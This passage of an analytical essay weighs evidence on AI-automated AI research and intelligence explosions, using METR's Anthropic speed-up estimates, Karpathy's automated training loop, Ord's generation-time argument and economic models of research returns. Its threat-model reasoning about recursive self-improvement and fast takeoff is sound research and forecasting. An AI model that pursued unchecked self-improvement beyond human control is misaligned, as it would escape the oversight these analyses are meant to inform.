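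Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), instead estimated the gain from Anthropic's code figures. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output is multiplied by *M*^*β*, where *M* is the factor by which code increased and *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI. If researchers produce eight times as much code and coding had taken half of their time, their output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If coding had taken only a quarter of their time, the multiplier is about 1.7. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic has warned that the code figure overstates productivity, which suggests that this assumption is too generous.

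None of these numbers measures how fast the models themselves improve. Anthropic's estimates of that were lower, and they rose during the autumn. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September found no sustained doubling of the pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The later card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put it at about 1.7 times.

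The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with access to internal data and results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

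This differs slightly from AI doubling the pace of research. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI has therefore multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. METR's central estimate is thus compatible with the system card's finding that AI had not yet produced a lasting doubling. With METR's high figure of 3 instead of 2, the same calculation gives about 2.1.

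The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every company's models gave 1.4 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may improve faster than on research as a whole, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers cannot examine much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

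Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He also noted METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. So far, then, the speedup has come mainly from people working with AI.

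### A small complete loop

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a miniature version of the research process that runs without human intervention. An AI agent receives the code that trains a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes it. Then it starts again.

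Karpathy left the agent running for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also worked on a larger model. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by about 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The agent had the ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and judged the results, so the experiment contains every step of staged research on a tiny scale. But the agent was improving a different model, not itself. It was no better at finding the 700th change than the first, except for what it could learn from the record of earlier attempts. For the loop to become recursive, someone would have to use such findings to train the agent's successor. Karpathy had also chosen the goal and the score in advance, and people still mostly make those choices for the companies' agents.

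### Christiano's predictions

In his 2022 exchange with Soares, Christiano listed several things he expected over roughly the next five years. Most of that time has passed.

| What Christiano expected | Grade in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI improves AI through ordinary programming and experiments, by trying many things and taking small steps | Borne out |
| AI systems become more useful along fairly smooth trends, with no odd behaviour near a threshold | Borne out so far |
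| When AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year of value in other fields, with a median guess of about $1 trillion | Too early to judge |
| The most powerful systems come from large laboratories, with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars | Borne out |

Christiano's first prediction has been very accurate. Claude and OpenAI's agents write code in the same languages as people, use the same tools, and spend much of their time on debugging and repeated trials. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Christiano also expected automated research to rely heavily on human oversight, which is true of the agents that wait for instructions most of the time. He was less accurate in expecting it to rely on imitating people. Recent gains in coding owe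 a lot to reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that work, whether or not a person would have made them.

Christiano's record on smoothness is good but less clear-cut. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Christiano expected progress to speed up, so a sudden jump would count against him but acceleration alone does not. Results from Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single large step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that.

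*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update on public models, reports that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. This casts doubt on Christiano's expectation that standard benchmarks would remain a meaningful guide to the pace of research. If the tests fail just as progress speeds up, it will be hard to tell smooth progress from a sudden jump.

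Christiano's prediction about money applies once AI has doubled the pace of AI research, which may not have happened yet. By METR's figures, AI's own contribution is somewhat less than a doubling, with a wide margin of error. The value AI produces in other fields is even less certain. The leading AI companies each take in tens of billions of dollars a year, but customers may gain much more than they pay, and some of what they buy goes into developing more AI. If the pace of research clearly doubles while AI's value in other fields is still well below hundreds of billions of dollars, Christiano will have been wrong about the order of events. Chan and colleagues, who expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, will have been closer to right.

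The last prediction is hard to dispute. Every large speed-up described here relied on systems from companies with enormous computing budgets. Karpathy's experiment shows that one person can run an automated research loop, but he needed a capable model to do it.

These results would be evidence against self-rewriting only if its defenders had expected something different by now, and they mostly made no firm predictions. In his reply to Christiano, Soares said his disagreement did not rest on recursive self-improvement, and he gave no competing forecasts for the following five years. Yudkowsky described a seed AI that would depend on its programmers at first, which is consistent with a long period of human-led progress.

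The evidence does count against two more specific ideas. One is Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI might program very differently from people, which does not describe the systems that now write most of the code. The other is a view Christiano understood his opponents to hold, that people would still be doing most of the research just before takeoff, in a world much like that of 2022. A fast takeoff now would start in companies where agents already work more hours than the staff.

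## How long one round of improvement takes

Agents at AI companies can write and test code in minutes, but their work doesn't produce a better model until someone trains one. An AI that successfully edited its own network would improve immediately. The length of a round is therefore the clearest measurable difference between staged research and self-rewriting.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of one round of improvement the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In a human population, it is the average age of parents when their children are born. In AI, it is the time from the start of work on an improvement until the improved AI can start on the next one. When Yudkowsky required the rounds of an explosion to be "prompt", he meant that the generation time must be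 short.

### From seconds to decades

The slowest rounds involve hardware, and they get slower as companies grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to obtain it. If OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing at its recent pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

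Changes to software take anything from seconds to months:

| What changes | Length of one round | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Seconds to write an edit, but about four hours to write and test one in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Ord; Zhang and colleagues' two weeks for 80 variants |
| Weights of a small model, by brief fine-tuning | 30 to 45 seconds, including a test | Zweiger and colleagues' SEAL experiments |
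| Weights of a leading model, by post-training (the stages after the initial training) | Far shorter than the initial training in early 2025, but getting longer | Forethought |
| A new leading model, trained from scratch | Three months or more for the training run alone | Chan and colleagues |
| New chips | Years, because of manufacturing | Chan and colleagues |
| New factories and data centres | Years, because of construction | Chan and colleagues |
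| A new way of making chips, such as a successor to today's most advanced lithography | Decades | Ord |

The table has no row for an AI that edits its weights directly because no system can yet do this usefully. Such an edit might take seconds, like an edit to a scaffold, but the AI would still need time to find the edit and probably to test it.

The time between a company's model releases can be shorter than one round of improvement. Suppose a company starts a three-month training run at the beginning of every month. Once the first run finishes, a new model appears each month. But if the April model produces a good idea for training, the earliest run that can use it starts in April and produces a model in July. The round still takes three months, or longer if the idea needs testing first.

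### Why infinite growth needs rounds that shrink to nothing

Several recent models of an intelligence explosion use equations from economics. The simplest is d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, where *A* is the AI's ability, *t* is time, *k* is a constant, and *p* determines how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Ability grows exponentially if *p* is 1, and reaches infinity in a finite time if *p* is even slightly above 1. With *k* = 1, *p* = 2 and time in years, an AI that starts at 1 reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months, 8 after ten and a half months, and infinity after a year.

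Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. People who use these equations usually mean that ability could rise very steeply until something the equations leave out slows it down.

The equation leaves out the length of a round. It treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Ord compares the process to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. The noise grows in steps, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone each time. If the two are 30 metres apart, a step takes about a tenth of a second, and a continuous equation is accurate enough for most purposes, but it is a much worse approximation when a step takes months.

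Suppose the AI in the example gains *A*² once per round instead of continuously. Its ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite after any number of rounds. If every round takes at least a second, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so ability can't reach infinity by then, however large the gains are.

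Ord then considers rounds of varying length. He proves that ability grows without limit by a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The lengths of all the rounds, *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ and so on, add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds, Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ and so on, add up without limit.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total but the gains in ability do not, infinitely many rounds fit before some date, and ability passes every level by then. Otherwise, ability stays finite at every date. If the lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, ability never rises by more than that total, even after infinitely many rounds.

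The total time can grow without limit even if the length of each round shrinks towards zero. This happens if the rounds take 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on, with each round's length being 12 months divided by its number. The first thousand rounds then take about seven and a half years, and the first million take more than fourteen. But if the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into 24 months.

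The condition on gains is much easier to meet. An AI could gain 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, and its total gain would still grow without limit. Large gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, every round multiplies ability by 2^*A*, but round *n* takes 1/*n* units of time, so ability never reaches infinity. In another, round *n* adds only 1/*n* to ability but takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time, and ability does reach infinity.

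Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could make the generation time arbitrarily short, but growth could still be faster than exponential. He gives the example of an AI whose ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the rate kept rising like this, the AI would be about 310 times as capable after a year, compared with about 3 times at a steady 10 per cent a month, but its ability would never become infinite. Rising growth rates would therefore be evidence of acceleration, but not evidence that ability would reach infinity in a finite time, as the continuous equation predicts.

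An infinite score is also more impressive on some scales than on others. Engineers sometimes measure a system by the average time between its mistakes. If an AI stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, that average becomes infinite, but its accuracy on those tasks has only reached 100 per cent. It could still be worse than people at everything else.

### Solomonoff's doublings

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, wrote about these dynamics long before the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he set out a series of future milestones for the field. By his figures, self-improving AI would arrive between 1991 and 2045.

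Ord describes a simple model from the same paper. Computers double in speed every 24 months while people do the research, and then AI takes over. Each doubling also makes the AI researchers running on those computers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 24 months, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. These times add up to 48 months, so in the model the speed reaches infinity at month 48.

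Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings are unaffected and still end at month 46.5. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. From then on, speed follows ordinary exponential growth and remains finite at month 48 and every later date.

The result depends enormously on the minimum:

| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings completed by month 60 | Total increase in speed |
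|---|---|---|
| 24 months (AI gives no speed-up) | 2 | 4 times |
| 6 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 3 months | 9 | 512 times |
| 1 month | 18 | about 262,000 times |
| No minimum | Infinitely many, by month 48 | Infinite |

Ord's theorem excludes only the last row. In practice, the important question is how short a round can get, because a minimum of one month still allows growth that people would find hard to distinguish from an explosion, whereas a minimum of six months gives society some time to react.

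Solomonoff's example is also about chips, which have some of the longest rounds of improvement. AI researchers could design a chip very quickly, but a factory would still have to make it. The example fits better if software efficiency doubles instead, because the AI can then use each gain on the chips it already has.

Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might follow a similar course. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. AI then shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises from year to year. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as the AI approaches some limit. This course assumes that every round improves the AI by the same proportion. How likely that is depends on whether improvements get harder to find.

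If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Ord points out that this steady speed-up would carry many of the same risks as an intelligence explosion.

### Small, quick edits

Short rounds help only if there is something left to improve. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that gets 0.1 per cent better every hour would become about 6,300 times as capable in a year, provided it never ran out of useful edits.

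If the self-editing AI ran out of successful edits after 200, it would stop after a little more than eight days at 1.22 times its original ability (1.001^200). A company that doubled its model's ability with each three-month training run would achieve a 16-fold gain in a year, from four rounds. The self-editing AI would have needed about 700 successful edits, made over 29 days, to double its ability once.

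Ord expects the gains from editing a scaffold to run out in this way. He thinks an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might make some improvements but is very unlikely to keep improving without limit while its underlying model stays the same. The gains in the scaffold experiments described earlier also levelled off or depended on the model, although those experiments were small.

Quick edits would be more useful alongside slow rounds. Suppose each new model doubles ability and also makes possible another 200 hourly edits, which together multiply ability by 1.22. Each three-month round then multiplies ability by 2.44, and four rounds multiply it by about 36, instead of 16 without the edits. Even so, the AI spends most of each round waiting for the next model.

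The self-rewriting view therefore requires a very large number of possible edits, and each edit must be fast. Direct changes to the weights might provide enough edits, but a scaffold has much less to change.

### Whether retraining would block an explosion

In staged research, the next model still needs a training run, however quickly the AIs work out how to train it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether this requirement would stop progress from accelerating. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and is less confident in its conclusions than usual.

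The note starts with a case where better software takes effect at once. Forethought estimates that after AI takes over all the research, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. The number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

Retraining adds a second step to each round, so to double the overall pace, a company also has to halve the length of training. One more doubling of training efficiency would let it train an equally good model in half the time, though companies would normally use such a gain to train a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

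Retraining has a larger effect on the most explosive scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double after one software doubling, with retraining it doubles after two.

Forethought also made a simple spreadsheet model of an explosion that starts suddenly, when AI takes over all the research and software is already improving about ten times as fast as it was in 2025. The model gives the number of months until AI becomes infinitely capable:

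| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. The effect is much larger than the first calculation's 20 per cent because the spreadsheet's training runs are still long when the explosion starts, while the first calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up.

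The column without retraining is closest to self-rewriting, since the AI benefits from each improvement as soon as it finds it. The explosion still lasts between five weeks and eight months, because finding improvements also takes time. Shortening it to days or hours in the model would require much faster research or much larger gains from each discovery, as well as instant edits.

The spreadsheet may understate the delay. It assumes that a company keeps training the same model instead of starting from scratch. It also uses continuous equations, in which training can become arbitrarily short. By Ord's theorem, if every training run took at least a week, the AI's capability would never reach infinity in the spreadsheet's model. The AI might still become extremely capable in a similar number of months. Forethought adds that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't spread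 training over enough chips at once.

### How long a training run has to be

Epoch AI studied 38 of the largest language models released since 2020 and found that training runs had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On this evidence, the gradual shortening in Forethought's milder calculation had not started by 2025.

But a company chooses how long to train. A longer run does more computation on the same chips, though it ties the company to the methods and hardware it had at the start. A rival that starts later can use better ones and overtake it. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues therefore concluded in *The longest training run* (2022) that runs were unlikely to last longer than 14 to 15 months. In 2025, Epoch AI used newer estimates of how fast methods and chips improve to lower the limit to about 9 months, and expected training runs for the largest models to reach it around 2027.

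Such a limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose a run must finish on a certain date and lasts *L* years. Its computation is proportional to *L*, but its methods and chips are *L* years old when it finishes. If these improve at a continuous rate *g*, the value of the run is proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, or about 4.05 together. This makes *g* about 1.4 and the best length about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate.

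If automated research made methods improve ten times as fast while chips improved at their usual pace, the same formula would give a best run length of about one month. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to shorten their runs during an explosion. But a one-month run does only about an eighth as much computation as an 8.6-month run on the same chips, so part of the gain from better methods would go toward making up the difference.

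Forethought's longer study of automated research gives an example of how a company could divide such a gain. Suppose a training run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. If it repeated this, each round would produce a better model in less time than the last.

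Another way to avoid a long run is to keep improving the same model through post-training, without repeating the initial training. This is probably the fastest way to change a leading model's weights today, but post-training can now use more computation than the initial training. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training and more efficient training as possible ways to avoid the delay, and say it is unclear how much either can help.

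Automated researchers might also learn to add new abilities to a finished model by changing only part of it. That would make staged research similar to self-rewriting, and it might shorten the generation time more than any speedup of today's training.

### Thinking at machine speed

Defenders of self-rewriting can reply that months are a long time only for people. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early and influential version of this argument in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, which compares human thought with natural selection. People can simulate the results of a change in their heads instead of trying every change in the real world, as evolution must, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations much faster than people to make a similar leap beyond them, and to create still more intelligent successors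 in even less time.

An AI that thinks about 50 times as fast as a person, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, does a year's thinking in about a week. During a 90-day training run, it would have the equivalent of more than 12 years to plan the next one.

As in any partly automated project, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain. Suppose a round consists of 60 days of thinking and coding followed by 90 days of training. If AI does the thinking and coding 50 times as fast, that part takes just over a day, and the round falls from 150 days to about 91, which is only 1.6 times as fast. If training is also cut to 30 days, the round takes about 31 days, which is 4.8 times as fast as the original.

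Karpathy's small automated research loop shows the same limit. Seven hundred five-minute training runs take about 58 hours one after another, so training must have taken up nearly all of the experiment's roughly two days. An agent that thought a million times faster would have finished only slightly sooner, although it might have chosen better changes to test.

Vinge's comparison also works less well for AI training than for many other problems. An engineer can simulate a bridge much faster than anyone can build one. But a training run is a computation, so an AI that simulated every step would need at least as much computation as the run. To save time, the AI has to predict the result without going through all the steps.

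Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from small ones. According to Forethought, OpenAI did this for GPT-4 using models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Automated researchers could also find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and study each result more thoroughly than people have time to. All of this would produce more progress per experiment. In the strongest form of the machine-speed argument, an AI that understood its own network well enough might need very few experiments, but present systems lack that kind of self-understanding.

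Adding researchers can't always remove the wait either. Many copies of an AI can test separate ideas at the same time if there are enough chips, but an experiment that builds on an earlier result can't start until that result is in. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that there are limits to how fast physical hardware can operate.

Nobody has good measurements of how much these delays would matter. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training runs and other slow processes would slow automated research. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

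## Whether each round makes the next one easier

Short rounds of improvement would not produce an explosion if each round took far more work than the last. As AI software gets more efficient, the same chips can run more automated researchers, but the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Most estimates of whether automated research would accelerate start from an equation that economists use to model these two effects.

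### The condition for acceleration

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research contributes to economic growth. For AI, it is:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant. The other two numbers describe how research works:

- *λ* measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
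- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a fixed number of researchers can improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows down whenever *β* is above 0. Full automation changes this because better software also provides more researchers. Ord writes AI labour as *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the computation available for running AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

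(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

If the stock of chips stays the same, *C* is constant, and the growth rate rises with *A* only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Chan and colleagues express this using the returns to research effort, *r* = *λ*/*β*, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Forethought's toy example of AI researchers who write papers, *r* is about 1.7 if each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, and about 0.6 if it takes three times as many.

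Ord uses *r* differently, for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*, which appeared as *p* in the previous section's equation for infinite growth. The ratio and Ord's exponent are above 1 in the same cases, but they are equal only if *β* is 1 or *λ* equals *β*. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

The equation also shows how long acceleration would take. If efficiency starts by growing at a continuous rate *g* a year, its growth rate rises tenfold in 0.9/((*λ*−*β*)*g*) years. Suppose *β* is 1 and efficiency initially triples every year, which makes *g* about 1.1:

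| *r* | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 16 years | 10^20 times |
| 1.2 | 4.1 years | 100,000 times |
| 1.4 | 2.0 years | about 320 times |
| 1.9 | 0.9 years | about 13 times |

An *r* slightly above 1 is not enough for an explosion in practice, because software can't become arbitrarily efficient on a fixed number of chips, and *r* must fall below 1 as efficiency approaches its limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 after full automation. If the limit is at the low end of that range, a tenfold acceleration would use up most of the possible improvement at *r* = 1.2 but very little at *r* = 1.9.

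Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also make themselves smarter. Chan and colleagues similarly note that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can measure *r* for fully automated research yet, so researchers estimate it from human research. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown.

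Forethought collected estimates of this kind from Epoch AI. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The others were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought puts the figure for graphics chips at about 5, though this includes all research spending and may be too high.

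In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only one of the three intervals excludes a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

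Chan and colleagues used these results to estimate how fast progress might accelerate. Across the three areas, *λ* averaged 1.40 and *β* averaged 1.01. At those values, each doubling of efficiency would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings. They calculated that reaching that speed would take about 17 months, assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now.

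This may be too slow, because a company that had just automated its research would have far more researchers than it has now. Forethought guesses that efficiency might then double every month or two. If the first doubling took one month, Chan and colleagues' calculation would give a total of about four months.

But their figure for *λ* is surprisingly high. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that extra researchers get in each other's way, so *λ* is at most 1. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17.

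The estimates of *r* could also be wrong for several other reasons:

- Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors of papers in each field. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, and an error in the growth of the workforce becomes an error in *r*.
- Computing power grew rapidly during the same years. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from larger experiments, which would make *r* too high for a fixed stock of chips.
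- Most estimates cover only the initial training of a model. They leave out later training and better scaffolds, which would make *r* too low.
- Economists have tested the equation on fields that grow by a few per cent a year. An automated workforce might grow by more than that in a week.

Forethought tried to adjust for some of these problems. It raised its best guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and improvements after initial training, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. The middle of that range favours acceleration, but a figure of 0.5 would mean each doubling of efficiency took twice as long as the last.

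### Experiments and the chips they need

Automated researchers might have far more ideas than they could test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. If there were a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computation for experiments.

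Economists often describe this problem with the following formula, in which *E* is the computation for experiments and *R* is the total research effort:

*R* = (½*E*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The number *ρ* describes how well labour and computation can replace each other. If it is negative, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. If it is zero, the formula becomes *R* = √(*EL*). Small differences in *ρ* matter a great deal when labour grows and computation doesn't:

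| Increase in research labour | Increase in research effort if *ρ* = 0 | If *ρ* = −0.2 | If *ρ* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 24 times | 2 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 times | 2 times |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* says that if *ρ* is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. This gain would still be enormous, but it would be a one-off. Once progress reached that speed, more researchers would add nothing, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

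In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers' labour can replace computation. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the companies responded to changes in the relative price of the two. If companies buy much more computation per researcher when computation gets cheaper, this suggests that one can easily replace the other.

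Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model, one assuming that useful experiments have to get larger as the largest training runs do, and one assuming that they don't. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion. If they don't, the evidence doesn't rule one out. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

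Better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, as well as providing more researchers, but it may not let a company run more experiments. Suppose a company discovers how to train any given model with half the computation. It can repeat last year's experiments on half the chips, or run twice as many on the same chips. But it will probably also use the discovery to train a better model, one that would have needed twice the computation before. If a useful experiment has to be 1 per cent of that model's size, it needs as many chips as last year's experiments did, and the company can't run any more of them.

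The disagreement is therefore about how well small experiments predict what will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. But a method can work well in a small model and fail in a large one, and nobody knows how often better analysis could predict this.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies test the question directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computation. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour. Companies could also take the even cheaper approach of asking their managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computation, or both.

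### Methods that need larger training runs

Some discoveries are useful only to a company with enough computing power. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, greatly improves large training runs but helps small ones much less. If many discoveries are like this, a company with a fixed stock of chips will benefit less from new ideas than past progress suggests.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found, as Cunningham and colleagues report, that better methods for initial training had improved efficiency by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only about 1.5 for small ones. Most estimates of software progress assume instead that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale.

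Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simple equations for AI capability, *C*, where *A* is the quality of the software and *T* is the computation used for training. Under the usual assumption, *C* = *A* × *T*, so a tenfold improvement in software always multiplies capability by ten. In an extreme alternative, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better software helps only until *A* reaches *T*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* to 1,000 has no further effect until the company gets more chips.

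A more hopeful possible explanation of the same finding is that researchers found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept building larger clusters and paid them to look for such methods. If computing power stopped growing, automated researchers would have a strong reason to look for ways to use a fixed amount of it better. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid improvement might still be possible this way, but past rates of progress would then be a poor guide, because they come from a search for a different kind of method.

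### Data and judgement

Training also needs data, and people may not produce enough of it. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

AI companies have partly got around a lack of data by using reinforcement learning. AI research suits this approach unusually well, since an agent can change some training code and soon measure whether the result is better. Biology suits it less well because feedback often requires slow, expensive experiments. A lack of data might therefore do little to slow AI's improvement at AI research, while limiting what it could do in other fields.

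Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. AI could rapidly get better at optimising AI software while improving more slowly at most economically useful work. They consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, though a discovery made in pursuit of a higher benchmark score could be useful everywhere.

AI may also be good at only part of AI research. Suppose a training run spends equal amounts of computation on two processes, and automated researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that process's computation to zero, the run would still need half as much computation as before, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect this uneven ability to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve limit it.

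METR found some evidence that the easy improvements run out quickly. It asked an agent to speed up the training of a small language model, and compared its spending with that of human contributors, whose work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agent's early improvements cost little, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agent's results come from a single run, but they suggest that using a better agent would help more than spending more on the same one.

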